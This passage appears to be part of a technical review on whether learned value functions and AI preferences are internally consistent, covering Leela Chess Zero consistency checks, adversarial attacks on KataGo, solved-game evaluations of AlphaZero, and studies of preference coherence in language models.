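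Zhao and colleagues also prove that tree search with path-consistent values finds the best path if it runs enough simulations. Their proof assumes that the estimated total reward is correct for every state on the best path and lower on average for states elsewhere. Path consistency alone guarantees neither condition, since a network can give every state on a bad path the same high value.

### Using disagreement as a warning

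An agent can also use inconsistency to find where its knowledge is unreliable. In *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2021) have the agent estimate the same value from the value function alone and by simulating one, two or more steps with its model before using a stored value. In the opening example, the estimates for A would be 5, 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.43 and 0.81 × 3 = 2.43. The spread between them suggests that the agent's knowledge is unreliable near A.

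Filos and colleagues tested this on five video games that generate new levels automatically. The estimates agreed closely on training levels and less closely on unseen ones. As the agent trained on more levels, the disagreement on unseen levels shrank and its scores there improved.

They also used the signal to guide exploration in a simulated walking task. In the hardest version, the agent got no reward unless it was already walking fairly well. An ordinary agent, Dreamer, scored 80 out of 1,000 on average. Planning with the average of the estimates raised this to 210, and seeking out actions on which the estimates disagreed raised it to 330. Each method was run only three times, so these averages are uncertain.

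The agent gathers new data where its estimates disagree, but trains its model and values as usual. Filos and colleagues point out that this avoids degenerate answers, because the model and values still have to match real experience. But the estimates can agree and still be wrong. For example, an agent that stored a value of 4 for every item and predicted 0.4 points for each swap would get the same estimate however many steps it simulated.

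More recent work still trains for consistency but limits how much the network learns from its own predictions. *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict where an agent will be after a random number of steps. The loss trains long-range predictions to agree with combinations of shorter ones. It also compares the model's predictions with the next state the agent observed, uses fixed targets for the other comparisons, and checks agreement across time ranges on only a small part of each batch.

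The comparison with observed states can still have little weight. The formula gives it 1% when the long-range discount is 0.99 and the shorter-range discount is 0.9. The rest goes to comparisons with the model's own later predictions, although these also start from a recorded step. Farebrother and colleagues report that the consistency loss reliably improves long-range predictions. Unlike an agent's reward predictions, these predictions don't measure how good outcomes are, so the result bears only indirectly on preferences.

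### When the penalty changes the goal

If an agent learns its own reward model, a consistency penalty can change which outcome it treats as best. Suppose the model correctly predicts 1, 2 and 3 points for stopping at A, B and C, but the value function gives C a value of 1. At B, an agent looking one step ahead values swapping at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so it stops for 2 points. If it searched two steps ahead, it would find the 3 points at C, value swapping at 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and swap.

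The direct loss removes this disagreement by raising C's value to 3. The reverse loss lowers the predicted reward at C to 1, and the residual loss moves both numbers to 2. With the reverse or residual loss, the agent stops at B however far it searches, because the model it searches with now contains the error too. Its values agree, and its choices fit a utility function that ranks B highest. But it no longer pursues the trained objective, which ranks C highest, and searching deeper no longer corrects this.

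Real experience at C would push the predicted reward back towards 3. But an agent that starts at A or B and now prefers to stop at B will reach C only if it explores. AlphaZero's search avoids this failure because it takes final results from the rules. MuZero predicts them, so such a penalty could change which results its search looks for.

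## Testing trained game players for remaining inconsistency

Nobody knows the correct value of most chess positions, so we can't measure a chess program's value error directly. But we can compare its values for two positions that must be worth the same. If the values differ, at least one is wrong, but as with the Fibonacci table, we can't tell which from the comparison alone.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this idea to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learns much as AlphaZero does. Leela scores a position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). In the main tests, it searched 400 nodes, or positions in its tree, before giving a score, which is enough for superhuman play. A post of the same title about the work describes the win probability as the key quantity Leela uses to make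 decisions.

The team used four checks:

- Forced moves: if a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change who is winning, so the score should stay the same.
- Recommended moves: the score should also stay the same after the move that Leela ranks highest.
- Mirrored positions: if White and Black exchange set-ups and everything else stays equivalent, the score should not change.
- Rotated and reflected boards: without pawns or castling, the direction of the board makes no difference.

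For the first three checks, the team took 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games. The fourth check needed positions without pawns, which are rare in such games, so the team generated 200,000 at random, with the same four pieces on each side. They then recorded the largest difference across several rotations and reflections of each position.

| Check | Differs by more than 0.05 | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
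|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated and reflected boards | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirrored positions | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |

A difference of 0.5 is a quarter of the scale, as large as the gap between an even game and one in which the player expects 75% of the points. Only 0.03% of positions changed that much after the recommended move, but that is still about 120 positions in a sample of 400,000.

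### The recommended-move check and the Bellman equation

Leela always scores a position for the player whose turn it is, so for correct values the Bellman equation becomes

v(s) = max over a of [−v(s′)]

where s′ is the position after move a, with the opponent to move. If Leela scores a position at 0.3 and then plays its recommended move, the new position should score −0.3. If it scores −0.1, the check records a difference of 0.2.

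This is nearly a Bellman check, but it follows only the recommended move, so it misses cases where another move leads to a better position. It also compares the results of two searches, the second starting one move later, instead of two stored values. A small change between them can be legitimate, because the outcome becomes less uncertain as a game goes on. Fluri and colleagues expect a drift of around 1/N when N half-moves remain (a half-move is one player's turn). With 50 half-moves left, that is around 0.02, well below the smallest threshold in the table.

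The forced-move check tests the equation exactly, since with one legal move there is no maximum to take. Its failure rate is lower, probably because every simulation from the first position has to pass through the second, so the two searches explore almost the same tree.

A change in score doesn't always mean a bad choice, because the recommended move may still be the best one available. But in one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move that gave White an opportunity to checkmate. After that move, Leela's estimate fell to 0%. Fluri and colleagues counted changes in score, so we don't know how many of the 120 or so large failures were blunders like this one.

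### What more search changes

The team repeated the recommended-move check with different amounts of search.

| Nodes searched | Differs by more than 0.05 | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% | below 0.01% |

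Of these results, the first row comes closest to measuring the distilled network's own Bellman error. Without search, more than half of the positions fail at the lowest threshold and about one in 30 fail at 0.5. Searching 400 nodes makes the largest failures about a hundred times rarer, but it makes failures above 0.05 less than three times rarer.

Increasing the number of nodes eightfold, from 400 to 3,200, cut the failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold. The decline was close to a straight line on a log-log plot. If that trend continued, cutting the number of failures above 0.05 by 90% would take nearly 80 times as many nodes.

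Random sampling also understates how bad the worst cases are. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to search for pawnless positions whose score changed when they rotated the board 180 degrees. The algorithm kept the positions with the largest differences, exchanged pieces between them, made small random changes and repeated. With Leela searching 1,600 nodes, the two scores differed by more than 0.5 for 0.05% of random positions, compared with 0.2% to 0.5% of positions in three runs of the targeted search.

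The targeted search found fewer small failures, with about 9% of its positions differing by more than 0.05, compared with 15% of random ones. This may be because it tried only one rotation. Even so, a targeted search is a better way to find out whether any severe contradictions remain than a larger random sample.

### Stockfish and the separation of strength from consistency

Stockfish, another superhuman chess program, uses a different search algorithm. It can evaluate positions with a small neural network or with an older formula that human experts designed. Fluri and colleagues adjusted the amount of search until each version played about as well as Leela with 400 nodes. The network version needed around 81,000 nodes and the formula version around 4.1 million.

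At those settings, 25.6% of positions failed the recommended-move check by more than 0.05 with the network and 17.0% with the formula. For differences above 0.5, the figures were 1.1% and 0.2%. These rates are higher than Leela's, but they aren't directly comparable because Stockfish reports a certain win as soon as its advantage is large enough, whereas Leela does so only when it finds a forced checkmate. This makes Stockfish's differences larger.

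Of the two versions of Stockfish, the one with the weaker evaluation was more consistent, and its extra search seems to be the reason. When limited to 81,000 nodes, it failed the recommended-move and mirroring checks about as often as the network version, although the network version would have beaten it in most games. On rotated boards it did much worse, failing by more than 0.05 in 25.9% of positions, against 7.5% for the network version. Playing strength is therefore an unreliable guide to consistency, because the two versions can fail some checks equally often despite a wide gap in strength, and can fail at different rates when they are equally strong.

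A failed check can also come from the search rather than from wrong stored values. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues repeated an earlier study that tested Stockfish on transformed positions. They found that some violations appear only at particular search depths, and that beyond a certain depth the method stops finding them. After studying the source code, they concluded that the discrepancies come from how modern chess programs explore the tree and aren't a bug. Leela's results without search are therefore better evidence of what distillation has put into a network than a comparison of two searches.

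*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) ran similar checks on six general language models' evaluations of chess positions. When it swapped colours, mirrored the board or changed the notation, the two evaluations differed by more than 300 centipawns, roughly the value of a bishop or knight, in between 13.0% and 40.9% of pairs. These failures are much larger than Leela's, though the scale is different and the models are not specialist chess programs.

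All of Fluri and colleagues' Leela results come from a single trained network. They show what happens when the program searches longer before a move, but they don't compare the network with earlier versions of itself. A search at play time can correct a bad value for one decision without changing the network, so we need other experiments to find out what training repairs.

### Solved games and the errors that search hides

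Researchers can check every value in a game small enough to solve completely. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe and compared its values with the correct result in every legal position. With search, it quickly learned to play optimally, yet many of its values were wrong. In about 4% of positions, the squared error was above 3 out of a possible 4, which means the network confidently predicted a loss in a won position or the reverse. The errors were largest in positions that rarely or never came up in training.

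In some of these positions, the network's policy still picked the winning move while its value predicted defeat. Grupen and colleagues measured this disagreement by comparing AlphaZero's usual move probabilities with the moves its values would favour with one step of lookahead. When they started training games from random positions, the large value errors almost disappeared, but policy and value disagreed even more than before, so accurate values don't guarantee that the two outputs agree.

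*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), a longer treatment of the same work, adds that the network's policy is only good enough for a search that combines many simulations to play well, and isn't optimal by itself.

To find bad values in 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, the team made AlphaZero play the move it rated worst on every turn, which took it into positions its search would normally have avoided. In 100,000 games of each, they collected endgame positions with large value errors, more than 10,000 in tic-tac-toe and more than 50,000 in Connect Four. Three separately trained networks all misjudged these positions, so the errors aren't just accidents of one training run. We can't infer how common such positions are, because the method was designed to find them.

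*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compared AlphaZero's moves with those of exact solvers. In 60 full games of Connect Four, AlphaZero chose a move that the solver rated best 78.5% of the time. In positions reached by random play, the figure was 58.9%, though only 56 were tested. Because the solver ranks faster wins higher and AlphaZero's training doesn't reward speed, some mismatches may have been harmless. But the first mismatch usually came within the opening two moves, and AlphaZero often gave up winning positions.

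The study also shows how errors get into the training targets. In 14.4% of the Connect Four positions that the solver scored as lost for one player, that player went on to win because the opponent failed to take advantage. AlphaZero would use each of those wins as the target value for a lost position. Game results can therefore differ from the correct values while both players still make mistakes.

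Better training targets reduced the mistakes but didn't always remove them. When Kong and colleagues added the solver's moves to the targets, the program's agreement with the Connect Four solver rose from 78.5% to 84.9% in full games and from 58.9% to 76.8% in positions from random play. They also used Chomp, in which players take turns removing blocks of squares from a grid and whoever has to take one particular corner loses. In Chomp, perfect play in full games didn't guarantee perfect play in positions from random play, or the reverse. On a 10 × 11 board, the program trained with the solver's moves made no mistakes in 60 full games but chose wrongly in 6 of 35 positions from random play. On a 9 × 10 board, it chose correctly in all 34 positions from random play but made at least one mistake in 26 of 60 full games.

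### Playing from the network alone

When a program plays without search, the network's errors affect its moves directly. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, measured how much strength AlphaZero and Leela lose in this case. Their tournament produced these Elo ratings:

| Program | Moves from the policy | Moves from the values | With 400 simulations |
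|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Choosing by value takes more computation than using the policy, because it means evaluating the position after every legal move. Still, a program's policy and value predictions can lead to quite different play, as the first two columns show. For Leela, choosing by value is 126 points stronger, enough to score about 67% against the policy. Adding search gains another 440 points, so the distilled values leave out a lot of what the search finds.

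Ruoss and colleagues also trained their own network to reproduce Stockfish's evaluations, using 15.3 billion examples and no further rounds of search and training. Its tournament rating was 2299, compared with 2711 for the version of Stockfish that supplied the examples. They measured the network's accuracy and playing strength but didn't test whether its values agreed with one another.

Their network can run into a problem much like the endless swap. Its input describes the current position with almost no history, so it can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw, and the team had to add a workaround. In a won position, several moves may all keep the win, a tie like the one at C in the items game without a discount. A player that breaks such ties badly can shuffle its pieces back and forth until it loses the win.

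Playing without search also changes which positions come up. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) points out that Leela's network learns from games played with search, while the weaker player without search reaches a different mix of positions. A network can therefore be quite consistent on its training positions and less so on the ones it meets when it plays alone. To address the mismatch in positions, the paper proposes training the network further on the searchless player's own games, with wins, draws and losses as the reward.

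### Do more rounds of training close the holes?

The best evidence on retraining comes from Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports a strategy that beats KataGo, a superhuman program that learns by self-play and search much as AlphaZero does. KataGo misjudges how safe ring-shaped groups of stones are, so the attacker gets it to form one and then captures it. The attacker loses to amateurs, but it can beat KataGo even when KataGo searches ten million positions per move. One of the researchers learned to carry out the strategy without a computer.

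A program can lose a game without having contradictory preferences. But if it scores its position as winning and then loses while playing its recommended moves, its values must fail a Bellman check somewhere during the game, because correct values account for the opponent's best replies. KataGo's ordinary self-play had not removed this error by 2022.

KataGo's developer then started a small share of the training games from positions that showed the attack, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether new attackers could still beat KataGo. They also ran nine rounds of attack and defence, alternately training KataGo against the latest attacker and the attacker against the latest KataGo. They then trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a different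 kind of neural network, in case KataGo's usual network design was the cause of the weakness.

| Program | Attack | Program's search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Different kind of attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
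| KataGo after nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Retraining repaired the errors it targeted. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers from earlier rounds. But attackers kept finding variations that worked. Human players see these variations as much alike and find them about equally easy to defend against, but the network didn't reliably apply what it had learned from one to the next.

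Training the attackers also took fairly little computation. The separate one used less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the program it beat, and the last one in the series used 26%. Retraining still helped somewhat by making the attacks less reliable, and more search protected the program well against the separate attacker.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is partly responsible. A program that only plays an opponent with the same misjudgement is unlikely to discover it. Their vision transformer result rules out one network design as the sole cause, but it doesn't show whether the problem comes from self-play or from a more general weakness of deep learning. They suggest that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work, but in their nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

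This suggests that another round of expert iteration corrects values in the positions it trains on and perhaps in similar ones. We would expect this from the failures in approximate training that Young and Sutton constructed, where agents had correct values on the route they visited and wrong ones elsewhere. However, the Go experiments deliberately added hard positions to the training data and measured wins, so they don't show how contradictions change over ordinary rounds.

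### The missing checkpoint experiment

Zhao and colleagues tracked one kind of disagreement during training and found that AlphaZero's values became more alike along its estimated best paths. Fluri and colleagues tested a single network. Kong and colleagues evaluated only their final networks and left earlier checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) to future work. The obvious next experiment is to apply the same tests to a series of checkpoints from one run.

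Every checkpoint should score the same three groups of positions: some from the training games, some from games the network plays without search, and some from random play or lines the program normally avoids. Researchers would have to keep the last group out of training. If contradictions disappeared only from the first group, distillation would be correcting the values of positions seen in training without making the agent's values more consistent in general.

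Each checkpoint should also score the positions without search and with several fixed amounts of search. If failures become rarer with a 400-node search but stay as common without search, the network has become a better guide for the search, perhaps because its policy improved, but its stored values are no more consistent than before.

The simplest measure of local disagreement is the difference between v(s) and the largest −v(s′) over all legal moves. Unlike the recommended-move check, this covers the whole Bellman equation. But an untrained network that gives every position a value near 0 will show almost no disagreement, like the table of zeros in Taxi, so disagreement may rise early in training. Researchers should therefore also report how widely the values vary and, in solved games, how far they are from the correct values.

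Contradictory choices need a separate test. In a small solved game against an opponent with fixed replies, each move by the agent determines the next position it faces. Suppose in one position the agent can reach a win or a draw and chooses the win, but in another it has the same options and chooses the draw. No utility function that gives wins and draws different values can make both choices optimal. There are only six ways to rank win, draw and loss without ties, so we can count the choices that conflict with each ranking and take the smallest count. For a competent player, the best-fitting ranking will be win, then draw, then loss, and the conflicts will be its mistakes.

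Loops like the endless swap can appear only in games where positions can repeat, which rules out Connect Four because discs never leave the board. Chess endgames with few pieces are suitable because positions can repeat and exhaustive databases give the correct results. Researchers could start each checkpoint in a won endgame and count how often it returns to an earlier position and then fails to win. They would need to record whether the network's input includes the game's history, because if it does, a repeated position is no longer the same state.

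The third measurement should be playing strength against a fixed set of opponents. The choice of opponents matters, since Ruoss and colleagues' network rated 2895 against humans online but 2299 in the tournament between programs. To separate consistency from strength, the experiment could borrow the method Fluri and colleagues used for Stockfish. It would give an early checkpoint enough extra search to play as well as a later one, then compare their consistency failures. A control run that keeps training on old search results would show whether the improvement depends on fresh search or only on longer training.

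Large contradictions are rare, so tests need big samples. At Leela's rate of 0.03%, a test with 10,000 positions would find about three, too few to show a trend. Targeted searches would find more, but researchers would have to run a new search against every checkpoint. In Go, the retrained program easily beat the attackers it had already faced, so a fixed list of known failures could shrink to nothing while new failures remained just as easy to find.

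## What is known about language models

AlphaZero's network gives every position a value, so researchers can compare the values of two positions directly. A language model is trained to predict text and usually has no value output, so researchers have to test its consistency by comparing its answers to related questions.

### Distilling board-game search into a language model

Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, used search records from board games to train language models. They first trained four EfficientZero programs by self-play, for Connect Four, Domineering, a simplified Othello and a game called Tic-Tac-Chess. These programs have value functions and run 50 simulations before each move. The team then turned their searches into text:

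1. From a given position, the game program searches and picks a move.
2. Software replays that move, the most visited alternative and sometimes one reply by the opponent, to confirm that the moves are legal and see what they lead to.
3. The software describes the results in words. It compares the two moves only if the search valued the chosen one at least 0.05 higher or the replay showed it reaching a better final result. The search's numbers never appear in the text.
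4. A language model trains on about 15,600 examples. Four-fifths of them ask for a move, and the rest ask simple questions about the board, such as which moves are legal.

The team tried two ways of training on the descriptions. In the first, the model learns to reproduce them. In the second, the model is given only the position and writes its own answer. A frozen teacher model, which is also given the description, predicts each next word of that answer, and training moves the model's predictions towards the teacher's.

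This training does not give the language model a value function, and the model never guides a later search. The game programs went through repeated rounds of search and training, but the language model receives their results only once, so this is distillation without expert iteration.

As a control, the team repeated the second method with moves from a simple rule-based player that does no search. The results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, were:

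| Training | Average on six maths tests | Win rate in unfamiliar games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 15% |
| Reproducing the search descriptions | 30.3% | 20% |
| Teacher with rule-based moves | 33.9% | 35% |
| Teacher with search descriptions | 36.6% | 45% |

The control achieved nearly four-fifths of the best method's gain in maths and two-thirds of its gain in win rate, so search can account for only part of the improvement. Search may not explain all of the remaining difference either, because the two sets of examples also differ in their positions and in how they justify each move.

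The benefit was less clear in other models. Llama-3.1-8B won 50% of its games after training on either search or rule-based moves, up from 45%, and its maths scores fell slightly. Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on won 62.7% after training on search and 55.8% after training on rule-based moves, but its average maths score hardly changed.

Molfetta and colleagues measured accuracy, wins, legal moves and how often a model chose the move that a fresh search selected. None of these measures shows whether the model's evaluations are consistent with each other. A model could usually choose the search's move and still describe a position as won before the move and lost after it. Researchers could easily adapt the recommended-move check for Leela to test this by asking the trained model who is winning, playing its chosen move and asking again.

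### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Most direct measurements of consistency come from asking models about their preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked about each pair in both orders, usually ten times per prompt, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

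They then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The team fitted the averages and variances to some of the choices and tested how well they predicted the rest.

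As models got larger, the predictions became more accurate and preference cycles became rarer. The largest models had cycles in less than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes. A model that picked the winner of each pair at random would have cycles in a quarter of triples.

One experiment by Mazeika and colleagues resembles a Bellman check. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible final outcomes. Suppose the good outcome has a utility of 10 and the bad one 0. A start with a 70% chance of the good outcome should then be worth 7, and one with a 20% chance should be worth 2. For each scenario, they looked for rewards on the two final outcomes that would explain the model's utilities for all four situations. The fit improved with model size, but it was much worse when the scenarios had unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.

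This is evidence that larger models value some situations for what they lead to. But the team fitted the rewards to the model's answers, so a good fit shows that the answers are consistent with some set of final utilities, which need not be the ones anyone wanted. The scenarios also have only two steps, so they don't test long chains of decisions, where a wrong stored value can cause an endless loop.

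The models followed their fitted utilities less closely when they could answer freely. When the team asked questions such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time.

How we treat ties also affects these results. Some models always pick option A, or always option B, when they have no clear preference. Taken literally, these answers mean the model prefers x to y in one order and y to x in the other. Mazeika and colleagues average the two orders and treat the result as indifference. They support this by showing that averaging makes the utility function fit much better across many models. This treatment is also reasonable under Wentworth and Lorell's convention that an agent may do anything when options tie. But averaging removes one kind of contradiction before the test begins, so the fitted function describes a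 model's averaged choices better than it describes any single answer.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the models differed in their data and training methods as well as their number of parameters. They came from several companies and had all been released by the end of 2024.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting for seven newer models and four kinds of outcome: religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the remaining choices on average, and at least 88.9% in every case. Model size made little visible difference, with Qwen3.5-9B (nine billion parameters) averaging 93.6% and the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2 averaging 93.4%. The paper's full title refers to a "utility-behavior gap", so a good fit to answers about preferences doesn't prove that those preferences guide a model's actions.

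### Preferences under small changes

A utility function can fit a fixed list of choices well and still fail to predict slightly different choices. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. They used a language model to write three weaker and three stronger versions of each outcome. They checked that each resulting ladder of seven versions, including the original, had a clear order, and kept 100 ladders.

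If a model prefers outcome A to outcome B, it should also prefer a better version of A to B. Otherwise its preferences form a cycle, in which it prefers A to B, the better A to A, and B to the better A. Ajayi and colleagues tested this with ladders, which are versions of one outcome ordered from worst to best. They had the model choose between each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. A ladder passes against an alternative if the model never chooses a better version less often than a worse one.

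| Model | Passes without reasoning | Passes with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning before answering helped all three models. Size had no consistent effect, since Mini did better than the full model both with and without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation may have made the smaller models more coherent, but say this needs more research. By distillation they mean training a small model on a larger one's outputs, which need not involve search.

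The ladders are a harder test than the random triples, which may explain why these failure rates seem at odds with cycles in fewer than 1% of triples. Three outcomes drawn at random from a list of 500 will often differ greatly in value, so a small error doesn't change their order. The ladders compare versions that are close in value, and a single reversal among the seven is enough to fail. With 20 trials per comparison, one changed answer moves the rate by five percentage points, so noise can cause some of the failures.

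The ladder test can also be too lenient. A model that never chose the ladder outcome, however strong the version was, would pass with a constant rate of 0%. A model that always answered "A" would also pass, with a constant rate of 50%. The pass rate should therefore be paired with a measure of whether the model responds to the differences at all, and Ajayi and colleagues add measures of the overall trend.

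A model that ranks options consistently may still assign them inconsistent dollar values. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied language models that estimate how much a person would pay for something. If the person would pay $10 for one item and $4 for another, a $6 payment should make them indifferent to exchanging the first for the second. Ford and colleagues conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarize the models' estimates. These estimates concern someone else's preferences, so the findings don't directly contradict Mazeika and colleagues' results. The inconsistency does matter for an assistant that uses such estimates to act on a person's behalf.

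Improving one kind of consistency may leave others unchanged. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's forecasts of future events were consistent. For example, a forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance of happening should give it a 30% chance of not happening. When the team prompted GPT-4 for one kind of consistency, the other kinds didn't improve. GPT-4 is now old, but the result is a good reason to test a newly trained model on checks that its training didn't target.

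### Errors that vary between attempts

Other researchers use "incoherence" for unpredictable mistakes. In a 2023 essay, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess theory of intelligence". *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it as the theory that more intelligent entities behave less coherently and are harder to describe as pursuing a single goal. Sohl-Dickstein, who also worked on the 2026 paper, supported the theory with a survey. One group ranked animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

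The survey measured impressions, and people may simply find it harder to summarize the behaviour of something that does more things. Hägele and colleagues replaced these impressions with a measurement. They ask a model the same question many times and divide its error into two parts. Bias is the error of its average answer, and variance is how much individual answers differ from that average:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

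Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same average squared error, but its average answer is correct, so all of its error comes from variance and its error-incoherence is 1. For multiple-choice questions, the team used a version of this formula adapted to probabilities.

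Error-incoherence differs from incoherence in preferences. An agent in the endless swap makes the same mistake every time, so its error-incoherence is 0 even though its choices are circular. Error-incoherence is also only the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so a model with less total error can score as more incoherent. If bias² falls from 4 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, total error falls from 8 to 3, but error-incoherence rises from 50% to 67%.

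Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on science, general knowledge, programming and safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. Error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so the team also compared answers to the same question, split at the median length. The longer answers had clearly higher error-incoherence, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones. Differences between questions therefore can't fully explain the result. But the comparison doesn't show that extra reasoning causes the variation, because a model may reason for longer on attempts that have already gone wrong.

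Changing the reasoning budget is a more direct test. Larger budgets slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, which fits Ajayi and colleagues' finding that turning reasoning on made preferences more consistent. But in both experiments the model does the extra computation while answering, as Leela does when it searches more nodes, so neither shows that training has made a model more consistent.

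Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Larger models were more accurate at every level of difficulty, but on the hard questions their bias fell faster than their variance as size increased.

In a smaller experiment that comes closer to distillation, the team trained networks to copy the steps of a simple optimizer moving towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but bias again fell faster than variance as network size increased. The team's interpretation is that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to follow it through a long series of steps. Expert iteration may not have the same effect, because the optimizer in this experiment doesn't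 search ahead through alternatives and the trained networks weren't used to improve it in further rounds.

Averaging the probabilities from E of o4-mini's answers divided the variance in its error by about E and left the bias unchanged. If bias² and variance both start at 4, averaging four answers cuts the variance to 1 and error-incoherence from 50% to 20%. This is one reason distillation might help, since a network that learned to reproduce the averaged answer might become more consistent without repeated attempts. Hägele and colleagues didn't train a model this way, and the network would also learn any bias in the average.

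### Training on answers that fit together

A language model can sometimes become more accurate without outside feedback, for example by debating with a copy of itself or learning from its own answers. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that several such methods all look for answers that are easy to predict from one another. They define the coherence of a set of answers a₁, a₂, a₃, … as

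χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ given a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ given a₁ and a₂) + …

In one example, a model answers which sauce goes with burgers and which goes with fries. It gives a probability of 0.3 to mayonnaise for both, and 0.175 to mustard for burgers with ketchup for fries. The mayonnaise pair has a coherence score of −1.74 and the mustard and ketchup pair has −2.51, so the mayonnaise pair is more coherent, even though mustard is the more likely answer for burgers alone.

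The method searches for coherent answers by repeatedly picking a question and generating a new answer to it based on all the other answers. Under ideal conditions, this eventually favours the most coherent sets of answers.

Qiu and colleagues' main theorem concerns learning from a limited number of correct examples, where a learner can overfit by matching the examples but getting other questions wrong. One remedy is to penalize sets of answers that take a long time to describe. Coherence provides such a penalty, because −χ is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the answers using the model's predictions. According to the theorem, the penalty of this kind with the best guarantee of accuracy uses the predictions closest to the process that produced the correct answers.

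This depends on several strong assumptions:

- The order in which the model sees the answers must not affect their joint probability. This holds for exact Bayesian reasoning, but only approximately for real language models.
- The model's predictions must already be close to the source of the correct answers. If the model has learned a widespread mistake, the mistaken answers may fit together best.
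- The guarantee applies to extreme worst cases. If the answers take about 1,000 bits to describe, the allowed probability of failure must be far below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The formula then gives a useful guarantee only with far more than 2,000 correct examples.

In practice, these methods often optimize coherence alone, without comparing the answers with correct examples at the same time. Qiu and colleagues argue that this can have the same effect as doing both at once if the model has already trained on such examples, but they only conjecture that the two are fully equivalent.

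They tested the method on a one-billion-parameter Llama model with sets of 100 school maths problems. Over 40 rounds, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. The best round in each run averaged 45.9%, but choosing that round requires knowing the correct answers. The model's weights never changed, because the earlier answers served only as examples in the prompt. When the team generated every new answer from the current set, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow range of poor ones. They reduced this problem by generating half of the new answers from the original examples.

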